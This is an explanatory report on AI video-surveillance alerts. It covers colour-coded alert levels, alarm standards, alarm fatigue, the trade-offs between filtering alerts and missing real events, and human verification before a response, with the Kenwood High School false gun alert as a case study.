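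The Istanbul figures suggest that staff may need help to understand the middle level, though they don't isolate the effect of colour, since yellow and white alarms also concerned different problems. In the first unit, nurses correctly identified 82% of white alarms but only 49% of yellow ones. The researchers then put a laminated card under each monitor, covering the alarm types, the settings and what to check. After 15 days, nurses correctly identified 62% of yellow alarms and responded to them in 30 seconds instead of 36. The comparison units hardly changed. Only one unit used the card, so something else about that unit may have contributed, but a card is cheap enough for a control room to try.

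### Red

People may act on red alerts before checking them. In Wiczorek and Manzey's laboratory experiment, participants repaired 63% of the containers with red alerts without opening the picture, although it would have shown for certain whether the alert was right. This was a reasonable way to save time, because 88% of red alerts were right and skipping the check would cause at most one or two needless repairs per 100 containers.

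The same habit would be more harmful with cameras. On the imaginary company's quiet days, guards who responded to every red alert without anyone checking the picture would mostly go to harmless scenes. It is unknown whether professional operators would skip the check as often as the participants did. They might be more careful because a mistake affects a person, or less careful because they fear being late to a stabbing.

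The design of the levels can encourage the habit. In the weapon-detection proposal, second-highest alerts need immediate verification, while "critical" alerts call for immediate action by law enforcement. The most intrusive response would therefore get the least checking. If the software mistook a tripod for a rifle and reported an active shooter, armed officers could be on their way before an operator had looked at the footage.

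### What the standards say about colour and priority

Hospitals and process plants have used alarm levels for much longer than camera operators have, and the levels in their standards have a different meaning from those in the Berlin experiments, where red meant "very likely". The Johner Institute explains that under IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, manufacturers set priorities mainly by how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would occur. A red light on a patient monitor therefore means that someone must respond immediately, even if such alarms are often false. A company that used the hospital colours for a confidence score would change their meaning.

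The standard assigns red lights to high-priority alarms, yellow to medium-priority ones, and cyan or yellow to low-priority ones. High-priority lights also flash faster than medium-priority ones. According to the wording published by Har-El, every alarm condition needs a visual signal, and systems with high- or medium-priority alarms should also make a sound if an operator isn't always present. The Johner Institute says the latest amendment includes sounds that indicate an alarm's priority and help staff locate its source. For example, the sound of a rattling pill bottle signals a problem with a drug or fluid.

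This suggests using a sound for red alerts in a camera control room if operators sometimes leave the screen or look after other equipment. In the example, a sound for yellow alerts would go off every 100 seconds, which hardly anyone could tolerate for a whole shift.

ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarms in process plants, focuses more on the purpose of each alarm than on its colour. ISA, the society that publishes it, describes a review in which plants determine the consequence, the operator's action and the priority for each alarm. The standard also sets a target of about 5% high-priority alarms, 15% medium and 80% low. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* explains that high priority effectively loses its meaning if too many alarms have it.

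Plants often miss this target. In a dissertation analysing company alarm data, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard share, or roughly a quarter to a third of all alarms. Emerson, which makes control systems for plants, suggests acting when the share exceeds 15%.

The imaginary company's levels pass this test easily, since about 21 of its 882 daily alerts (2.3%) are red. On the match day, the share rises to 12%, above the target but below the action limit. The rise isn't a fault, because there is more danger that day and 93% of the red alerts are real.

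According to exida, the target shares should apply to the alarms that operators actually receive. A company could put only one behaviour out of 20 in its red category and still send operators too many red alerts if that behaviour triggered constantly. Some practitioners instead score every configured alarm and assign the top 5% to high priority. Doing the same with each day's camera alerts would be a mistake. On a quiet day with 866 alerts, 43 would turn red, but only two dangerous clips exist, so at least 95% of the red alerts would be false. The target works better as a warning sign than as a way to set the boundary for red.

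### Staff who can't distinguish the colours

About one in 12 men and one in 200 women of northern European descent have some form of red-green colour blindness. In a control room with ten men, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − (11/12)^10 ≈ 58%.

Green, yellow and red are an unfortunate choice for colour-blind staff, who may confuse them. Screening applicants for colour blindness would exclude capable people and wouldn't help with a badly adjusted monitor or sunlight on the screen.

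The remedy is to show the level in at least one way besides colour. Red could be an octagon at the top of the list with the word "now", and yellow a triangle below it with the word "soon". A simple test is to display the screen in greyscale and check whether staff can still name every level. According to a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), plant alarms also typically combine several signals: a sound, a visual signal that usually flashes, and a message.

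The Berlin experiments had such backups too. Each level had its own panel and a message, such as "molecular weight is possibly too high" for amber, so the results apply to colour combined with position and words. Wiczorek and Manzey accepted only people who reported no colour vision deficiency, but a coloured border on its own might work less well even for people with normal colour vision.

### The Homeland Security colour scale

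The best-known colour scale for danger failed largely because people didn't know what to do at each level. In March 2002, the US government introduced five levels of terrorism risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Under the founding directive, officials had to consider how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent a threat was, and how grave its consequences might be. Each colour therefore combined confidence, urgency and severity, so people couldn't tell which of them had increased when the level rose from yellow to orange.

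The government never lowered the national level below yellow. It raised the level to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, and used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States. The directive listed general protective measures for federal agencies, but the government told the public little more than to be vigilant and carry on as usual, so airport travellers had no reason to act differently at orange than at yellow.

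A task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 found indifference at best and a lack of public confidence at worst. In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no colours. The new system began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a credible threat that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat in as much detail as secrecy allows, recommends what to do, and has an end date.

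The department had issued no such alerts by December 2015, when it added a bulletin for more general threats. Officials evidently wanted a way to share information that didn't justify an alert, much as a control room might want a yellow level.

Camera operators can resolve much of the doubt within seconds by looking at the picture, which the American public could not do. But yellow could become just as permanent for them. An end time for each alert would help here as well. If a yellow alert about two men shoving has gone unopened for ten minutes, the scene has probably changed, and the alert could move from the live queue to a list for later review.

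### Alternatives to a colour

Companies can present the same detection in other ways. In this invented example, the software has found two men grappling on a platform.

| Format | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Colour | Yellow |
| Stated probability | Fight, 7% |
| Ranked list | Second of five alerts |
| Plain description | Two people grappling, platform 2, north end |
| Required action | Look now |

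A stated probability conveys confidence most exactly, provided the score is calibrated for that camera and that kind of day. But the operator also has to know which probabilities justify which response. Many people would dismiss a 7% chance of a fight, although the cost rule justifies a glance at anything above 0.1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that, in tests of displays for computer-security alerts, badly matched confidence signals led to worse decisions than no signals, and attributes this to overconfidence and misuse of thresholds. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System Warnings* (2025) also advises care with numbers in warnings for drivers.

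Companies could instead tell staff how each level has performed. Wiczorek and colleagues told their students the true reliability of every level before the main test, which may be one reason they distinguished the levels so well. Companies could post a notice in the control room showing, for example, that 350 of last month's 600 red alerts were real, as were 180 of the 26,000 yellow ones. Staff would have to record the outcome of each alert, and the monthly average would still hide the difference between quiet days and match days.

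A ranked list shows staff which alert to open first, even among alerts of the same colour. However, an alert is always at the top, even on a night when nothing is wrong, so staff also need to know how far down the list to go. If the order changes with every new score, an alert may move just as someone is about to click it, so the software should keep the order fixed while someone is using the list.

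A plain description lets the operator apply information the software doesn't have. An operator who reads "person lying down, bench 3" may know that a regular visitor sleeps there. A survey of alarm displays for the nuclear industry, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends that an alarm system identify the problem and indicate its severity. The description should state only what the software measured, such as "in view for five minutes", and leave out guesses about the reason. Reading a description takes longer than seeing a colour, and a fluent sentence from a vision-language model might make a wrong detection more convincing.

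Naming levels after actions addresses the main weakness of yellow. *Trend Prediction and Operation Alarm Model Based on PCA-Based MTL and AM* proposes an alarm for a water pumping station that keeps the colours but attaches tasks to them. Yellow means that staff should watch the trend without taking emergency measures, and orange means that they should inspect more often and look for the cause. In driving research, *When there is no rush to take over* tested three-stage requests for the driver to take control, with the stages called information, warning and command.

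Even so, people can respond to an alert's form as well as its instruction. Nonoyama, Takahashi and Karikawa (2025) gave drivers in a simulator an advisory alert when there was time to spare and a more insistent one when there wasn't. The drivers responded differently to the two alerts, although both gave the same instruction.

Naming a level "send a guard" would also commit staff to a response too early, because a glance at the picture may change which response is sensible. The levels could instead be named for how soon someone must look, such as "look now" and "look within two minutes". The description would appear beside the level name, and the exact score would determine the order within each level.

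None of the experiments above compared all these formats, so this combination still needs testing. The company would also have to make the instruction part of the job. Under SINTEF's 2018 draft *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, job descriptions should include the responses that operators must make to automated detections. If a lone operator regularly has eight alerts marked "look now", the company needs either a higher boundary for that level or a second operator.

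## False alarms and alarm fatigue

People with alarm fatigue respond to alerts more slowly, less strongly or not at all after receiving many that did not matter. In a control room's log, other problems can look the same. An operator who takes three minutes to open an alert may have learned that alerts are usually wrong, may still be busy with earlier ones, or may have stopped paying attention in the tenth hour of a shift. A company needs to know the cause before it pays for a remedy, because rest would not make an operator trust alerts that are wrong 98% of the time, and more accurate software would do little for one who is half asleep.

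### When alerts are usually wrong

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often give mostly false warnings. Operators who notice this have a good reason to respond less readily, so those who ignore an unreliable alarm aren't necessarily tired or careless.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also differed in urgency, shown by green, yellow and red lights with matching cockpit sounds. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

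Matching is a poor strategy even when both kinds of mistake cost the same. If 75% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 75% of them, the person is right in

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of cases. Responding to every alarm would be right in 75%.

Matching could do far more damage in a camera room. At the imaginary company with 100 cameras, the software flags 18 dangerous clips a day, and 2% of all alerts are real. If operators opened a random 2% of alerts, they would see about one real alert every three days. This estimate goes well beyond the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and operators who get a picture with each alert would be unlikely to choose at random.

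How much staff should distrust an alert also depends on how they would respond to it. Under the cost rule, a guard can reasonably decline to walk to an average yellow alert, but an operator who refuses to open such alerts will miss real events. Staff who have walked to hundreds of harmless scenes may overlook this difference and stop opening the alerts too.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. An operator complies by opening an alert at once, and relies on the software by doing paperwork while the monitor stays black.

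In theory, false alarms should lower only compliance, because they make people trust alerts less but don't affect their trust in silence, while misses should lower only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group monitored the gauge without help. The others heard a synthetic voice announce faults and knew which kind of error to expect from it. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, 40 of them with a fault.

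| Automatic aid | Faults announced | False alarms | Average response time to a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but their effects differed greatly. Although the false-alarm-prone aid announced every fault, students using it were slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials. Those with the aid still reported 93% of its true alerts, but Dixon and colleagues infer that they agreed only after double-checking the gauge. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms.

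Their steering also suffered, even before any alert had sounded. This aid never missed a fault, so they could have ignored the gauge until they heard a voice alert, but they apparently kept checking it. False alarms had therefore lowered reliance as well as compliance, while misses lowered only reliance. The students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the faults the aid missed, and they trusted its rare alerts completely.

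Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses partly because people notice them more and may come to see the whole system as error-prone. Each group had only eight students, though, and the difference in steering between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. Some other experiments found that misses also lower compliance slightly.

The imbalance is probably greater in a camera room. The students' screen flashed green or red after each trial, so they learned of every miss. A camera operator sees every false alarm but may never hear about a fight the software missed. The operator could therefore trust alerts too little and be too quick to assume that a scene is safe when there is no alert.

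### Why air traffic controllers didn't stop responding

The best-known evidence against a "cry wolf" effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

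So controllers can be doing their job well even when they don't respond to an alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances.

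The controllers coped better than the students, although their alerts were about equally precise. About 55% of the alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, compared with 56% (40 of 72) for the false-alarm-prone aid in the laboratory. A likely explanation is that controllers follow the traffic all the time and often know whether two aircraft are converging before the computer warns them, so they can dismiss false alerts without missing true ones. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they complied less with the alerts and relied more on the system.

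The study could also have missed a moderate effect. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers only five facilities, which is very few for comparing false-alarm rates.

Camera operators are in a weaker position than air traffic controllers. If the monitor stays black until the software finds something, they have only the clip to judge by. Their alerts are also much less precise. The closest match in aviation is the upper airspace of western Africa, where *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) counted 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, 313 of them false, which is a precision of 0.6%. The paper warns that controllers may come to disregard such alerts. The average yellow camera alert is about as imprecise, but the controllers got fewer than one conflict alert a day and almost certainly had time to check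 it.

### More alerts than time

Hospital alarms are frequent, and most are invalid. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures of 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms being invalid, and up to 350 alarms per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two beds would hear an alarm about every two minutes. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) puts the share of false alerts in clinical monitoring at 86% to 99%.

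Hospital researchers have also found slower responses to true events where there were many invalid alarms. This is some of the best evidence for alarm fatigue in the workplace, but it doesn't show that distrust alone caused the delay. A patient whose monitor keeps sounding may also need more care, so the nurse may be late because they are busy providing it. Camera operators rarely have that problem, and they can check an alert without leaving their chair.

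Process plants have guidelines for the number of alarms. The best known is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191 and now in its fourth edition, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The scale usually quoted from EEMUA 191 applies to one operator in normal running:

| Average alarm rate | Rating |
|---|---|
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |
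| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| One every two minutes | Probably too demanding |
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |

ISA-18.2 leads to similar figures. In an article on checking alarm systems, ABB, which makes control systems, simplifies the standard to six alarms per operator-hour. ABB's *Tens, hundreds or thousands?* gives a maximum of two alarms in ten minutes.

One alert every 98 seconds is about 37 an hour. That is six times ABB's rule of thumb and worse than "probably too demanding" on the EEMUA scale. The imaginary company would need six operators on duty at all times to cut each operator's share to about six alerts an hour.

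Yet 37 ten-second glances take only about six minutes of the hour. A plant operator often has to find the cause of an alarm and adjust the process, which can take many minutes, so the guideline overstates the load from alerts that need only a glance. It fits better when each alert needs a decision and a written record. SINTEF recommends planning for a workload of 75% of working time. A lone operator with 37 alerts an hour would then have about 73 seconds to open each alert, check a second camera and make a note.

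In SecuritySA's *The consequences of false alerts* (2019), a control-room trainer describes what happens beyond that point. At one site, an operator had to log every false alarm, which took virtually all his time and left none for watching the cameras. In other control rooms, the trainer found systems that raised several alarms a second, and staff switched them off or put them in a corner. These are one person's observations, but the logging example shows that a rule meant to make operators take every alert seriously can keep them from watching the cameras.

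Averages also hide bursts. Suppose that half of the 1,044 alerts on the imaginary company's match day arrive within two hours. A lone operator then gets one about every 14 seconds. If the operator spends a full minute on a real fight, about four more alerts will arrive in that time, and any of them could show a second fight.

Ships have had much worse bursts of alarms. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports a peak of 4,691 in ten minutes, nearly eight a second. Fewer than half of the ships in that research stayed below 30 alarms an hour, and crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. Lloyd's Register's data from 11 ships confirmed what watchkeeping officers had described in its earlier research, that there were too many alarms when something went wrong. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes operators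 of oil and gas installations who acknowledge alarms during such floods without looking at them. A log that records only acknowledgements would wrongly suggest that they had checked each alarm.

### Long shifts and rare events

Operators' attention can fade even when alerts are few and all correct. Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. In *See no evil*, a review of research on camera operators, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues note that it has appeared in tasks as short as 10 or 12 minutes.

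Field studies of control rooms describe conditions that should make alarm fatigue worse. *Not the Usual Suspects* covers 13 rooms and 38 operators, with four to six hours of observation in each room. According to Hodgetts and colleagues, a typical shift pattern in these rooms was four 12-hour day shifts, two days off and four 12-hour night shifts. Operators reported feeling overwhelmed by the amount of information, and noise made it hard to concentrate. Another study of 13 rooms, by Gill and colleagues, found single operators responsible for up to 175 cameras. Statewatch's *UK*, citing research by Gill's team for the British Home Office, reports that half the control rooms were staffed for less than 24 hours a day and that understaffing contributed to the failure to detect crime.

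Operators on a British college campus watched 11 cameras around the clock and detected nothing in three weeks. They passed the time with newspapers and crosswords. In experiments, people are more likely to overlook a target when targets are rare. If this also applies to judging alerts, an operator who has dismissed 48 harmless clips may be quicker to dismiss the 49th, even if it shows a real attack.

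Experience can protect people from the decline. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 professional operators and 31 novices to find four types of behaviour in a 90-minute video. The participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Performance fell over time among the novices and among operators who did general surveillance at work. Operators who specialised in detection held steady for the first hour and then improved. But 90 minutes is only an eighth of a 12-hour shift, so the study provides little evidence of how well even specialists perform at the end of a night shift.

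Most of this research concerns people who search the camera pictures on their own. Alert software replaces much of that searching with waiting, which might be less tiring but could be more boring. Hodgetts and colleagues discuss evidence that brief interruptions can keep people alert, so a few more alerts might help on a quiet night. If the imaginary company showed its staff only red alerts, one would arrive about every 70 minutes, and an operator with nothing else to do might well be distracted by then, for example by reading.

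### What nobody has measured yet

No published study appears to have directly measured alarm fatigue with AI video alerts, that is, how operators' responses change after weeks of mostly false alerts. A 2020 University of Hull thesis found no empirical criminological research on newer kinds of intelligent cameras, such as those with advanced motion detection. Later studies have measured related things.

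In the closest experiment, *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2013), participants used a simulated system that helped them detect and track targets and displayed its confidence level. When the confidence information was reliable, their workload fell and they had more capacity for a second task. *Hybrid Security Systems* found that AI assistance reduced mental load for trained people and that untrained people had more trust and confidence with it. Both studies suggest that good assistance makes the work easier, but neither followed people through a long run of false alarms.

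A direct test of alarm fatigue would record whether and how quickly operators open each alert, and would include staged incidents to provide enough true alerts. Researchers could measure the effect of distrust by comparing weeks with the same number of alerts but different precision, the effect of overload by comparing weeks with the same precision but different numbers of alerts, and fading attention by comparing the first and last hours of a shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85% in the share of true alerts that operators open, they would need about 140 incidents under each condition.

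Without such tests, makers' statements about alarm fatigue are untested claims. DeepAlert, for example, advertises a monitoring platform that cuts "operator alert fatigue". Percentages also need caution. A filter that removes 95% of false alarms would reduce the imaginary company's 864 a day to 43, but it might also discard half the real alerts. A buyer needs both figures, though neither measures how people respond to the alerts they receive.

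### What the remedies cost in missed events

Companies can reduce the number of alerts in several ways, many of which computer-security centres have tried. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and other records on filtering, ranking and connecting alerts. The table below applies some of these remedies to the imaginary company. As before, a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a missed dangerous clip as 1,000.

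| Remedy | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 864 | 2 | 2,864 |
| Higher threshold, removing the 400 lowest-scoring alerts | 464 | 2.2 | 2,664 |
| Second model that keeps 95% of real alerts | 86 | 2.9 | 2,986 |
| Second model that keeps 98% of real alerts | 86 | 2.36 | 2,446 |
| Retiring an alert type with 421 false alarms and 1 real alert a day | 443 | 3 | 3,443 |

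Each of the two second models is assumed to remove 90% of false alarms. The weaker one saves the operator 778 glances a day, but using it is slightly worse than having no second model because it discards almost one real alert a day.

These totals assume that operators open every alert, which alarm fatigue makes doubtful. If operators ignore more than 5% of real alerts at 882 alerts a day but open all of them at 104, even the weaker model reduces the number of dangerous clips that nobody sees. The choice therefore depends on how much false alarms reduce staff attention, which nobody has measured for AI video alerts.

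Raising the threshold adds few missed dangers only while almost all the alerts it removes are false. Software that is poor at telling danger from normal activity has no range of thresholds where this holds. In Rashidi's tests, the threshold that made the two error rates equal missed about 35% of anomalous frames and flagged about 35% of normal ones, even on the scenes that supplied the normal footage. The extra misses may also go unnoticed. The trainer writing in SecuritySA gives the example of employees who steal for so long that the software starts to treat their behaviour as normal.

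Requiring evidence to persist over time can also reduce sensitivity. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that confirming events over several frames sharply reduced false alarms with a negligible loss of sensitivity. The loss was considerable in *INSPECT* (2026), a study of robot vision in which software checked statements about a scene. Averaging the software's judgements over time raised precision from 79% to 90% but reduced sensitivity from 42% to 33%, so it confirmed over a fifth fewer true statements. Buyers should ask for precision and sensitivity figures with and without this requirement, measured on footage from their own cameras.

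**A second model** that rejects false detections lets the first one use a low threshold. *OpenVeil* (2026) is a tool that obscures people in video before its release. In one setting with a threshold of 0.45, its detector found only 46% of the people, so the developers lowered the threshold and trained a second model to reject the extra false detections. *Cerberus* (2025) also uses two stages to detect unusual events in surveillance video. The first is fast and keeps over 95% of suspicious frames along with many normal ones. A vision-language model then describes the remaining frames for a final check.

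The second model can't recover anything the first one missed. With a sensitivity of 90% in the first stage and 95% in the second, the system catches 85.5% of dangerous clips. Both models also use the same picture, so if it is dark or half-blocked, they may fail on the same attacks.

According to IFSEC Global, some remote monitoring centres already run camera alerts through filtering software before an operator sees them. Such a centre should keep the rejected alerts and check some of them. With the weaker second model, checking 5% of them would mean opening 39 clips a day and finding only one real alert about every three weeks.

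**Grouping** alerts carries little risk on most cameras. The imaginary company's false alarms come from about 144 scenes a day. If each scene's entry stays open for two minutes, entries are open for 288 of the 144,000 minutes that the cameras record each day, or 0.2%. So a dangerous scene that starts at a random time on a random camera has a 1-in-500 chance of joining an entry that the operator may already have dismissed. But if half the false alarms come from one badly placed camera, that camera has an entry open for 10% of the day. The risk is also higher where harmless scenes turn dangerous, for example when friendly shoving becomes a fight.

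Grouping and filtering may still leave far too many alerts. At a large cloud-computing company, *AlertGuardian* (2026) cut one system's alerts by 95%, from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, or ten a minute. Further software then decided for each minute whether staff needed to act, and was right 98% of the time. That means about 29 wrong decisions a day, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those were problems the software missed.

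**Rotating staff** addresses fading attention but not distrust, since the next operator gets the same unreliable alerts. SINTEF recommends a five-minute break after 20 to 30 minutes of intense monitoring, while low-intensity monitoring can last up to three hours at a time. If a lone operator takes five minutes off after every 30 and nobody fills in, one-seventh of the alerts arrive during a break. For the imaginary company, that is 2.6 real alerts a day, including some about fights that will end before anyone looks. Seven people taking turns at six desks would avoid the gap, but each change requires a handover.

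Shorter shifts may also help. Intersec's *Watching brief* quotes British government guidance that 12-hour control-room shifts may carry more risk than eight-hour ones. Specialists may not need frequent rotation, since those tested by Donald and colleagues improved after the first hour.

Retiring an alert type removes all its false alarms, but the system then misses every future event of that kind. Process plants have good reason to try it. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms, and OE Digital reports that a small number of alarm points cause half of all alarms. It is better to repair some of these alarm points than to remove them. If a camera raises an alert whenever a branch moves, staff should reposition the camera or cut the branch before anyone switches off intruder detection.

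On the imaginary company's figures, retiring an alert type is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 1,000 of its alerts are real. For the type in the table, one in 422 is real, so the company should keep it. Before retiring a type, the company would have to check about 3,000 of its alerts without finding a real one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, which takes just over a week at 400 alerts a day. For a suspected gunman, where a miss might cost 100,000 units, it would have to check about 300,000 alerts, which takes about two years at the same rate. The company therefore can't justify dropping that type merely because none of its alerts has been real so far.

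## When a person must check an alert before anyone acts

Filtering and grouping reduce the number of alerts, but some of those that remain will be wrong, so a company must decide how far a response may go before someone has looked at the picture. Checking delays the response to a real attack, but it can spare harmless people a visit from guards or armed police after a false alarm if the checker notices the mistake and everyone involved hears about it.

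### From informing to acting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe ten levels of automation for decisions, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides and acts without regard to any person. Four arrangements matter most for camera alerts.

| Arrangement | Automation level | What happens after a possible fight | If the operator doesn't answer |
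|---|---|---|---|
| The software informs | 1 | The operator sees the picture and chooses a response | Nothing |
| The software recommends | 4 or 5 | The screen suggests sending a guard, and at level 5 one click sends the message | Nothing |
| The software acts unless stopped | 6 | A guard gets the message after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels it | A guard goes |
| The software acts at once | 7 to 10 | A guard gets the message immediately, and at level 7 the operator always learns of it | A guard goes |

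At levels 2 and 3, the screen would offer several responses to choose from.

The same paper separates four tasks that a computer can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one task but not in another. In Dortmund, software does nearly all the analysis, but staff choose the response without suggestions from the software. When a mistake could do serious harm, Parasuraman and colleagues are more cautious about automating the choice of action than the analysis.

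The last column of the table matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose four alerts arrive together, each takes ten seconds to check, and the system sends a guard unless the operator stops it within 20 seconds. The operator opens the fourth alert after 30 seconds, when the guard has already been walking for ten. On a crowded evening, such a system therefore sends guards to alerts that nobody has checked. A system that needs approval causes delay instead, because nobody goes to the fourth alert until the operator reaches it.

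A company can decide separately for each response whether a person must check the alert first. Software can safely bring a picture to the front of the screen by itself, because a mistake wastes only a few seconds. A person should check the alert before anyone sends armed officers to a school, because a mistake there could do much more harm.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched four teenagers who were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School. Gun-detection software from Omnilert had flagged something in the hand of 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos. Three officials had recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

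The system had two human checks. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's own monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them on. School safety professionals then validate or cancel each alert, and only a validated one should lead to a call to the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only for their information. The official timeline follows, with details from the state's inspector general for education.

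| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert's alert goes to 15 people, ten of them in the police department |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | The school district's head of safety, a safety manager and a school-safety facilitator from the police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
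| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students' legal complaint gives a slightly earlier arrival time, 7.21 pm, and describes eight officers, several with guns drawn. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that the officers who came had not seen the cancellation.

The inspector general's report explains how the principal missed the cancellation. According to the Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn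 after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the principal had sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police.

The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert called the alert a false positive that the system had handled as designed, according to Government Technology. The official check worked, since three people reached the right answer within two minutes, but any recipient with a phone could also pass the alert to the police. This followed from an early decision to favour speed. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that, when the district introduced the software, its head of school safety planned to alert administrators, resource officers and the county police together because "seconds matter".

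The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The office could not confirm that staff had attended the original training, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025. That month, software again flagged a possible gun at another school in the county, Parkville High School. Police went there and found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

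On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They want damages and a court order, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The order would bar the county and its schools from using the software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet ruled on the case.

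### The costs of checking and of not checking

The inspector general's figures show how much the two checks filter out. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 alerts reached the district and fewer than four needed the police. If the software had called the police for every object it flagged, officers would have gone out more than 2,500 times for each alert that warranted it.

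These figures show that the alerts reaching the district were a poor basis for sending armed officers before anyone had checked them. An average alert would have fallen below even the lowest threshold in the earlier example of the cost rule, 1% for a suspected gunman. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figures don't show that more than 99% of the alerts mistook a harmless object for a gun. According to the complaint, the software gave the crisp packet a 90% probability of being a firearm. If scores like that are common among the alerts, the scores can't be well calibrated.

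The check would also have delayed the response to a real gun. The officials took up to two minutes, and the police arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If the gun had been real and the journey had taken the same time, officers called at 7.04 could have arrived at 7.10, and officers called after the check at 7.12. During a shooting, people could be killed in those two minutes. The district could save some of that time by having a patrol car set off during the review and wait near the school, but only if a cancellation reliably reaches the car.

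Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a detection system in one school district identified six real firearms. Each detection gave staff a chance to act, which they would have lost if a reviewer had wrongly dismissed the alert.

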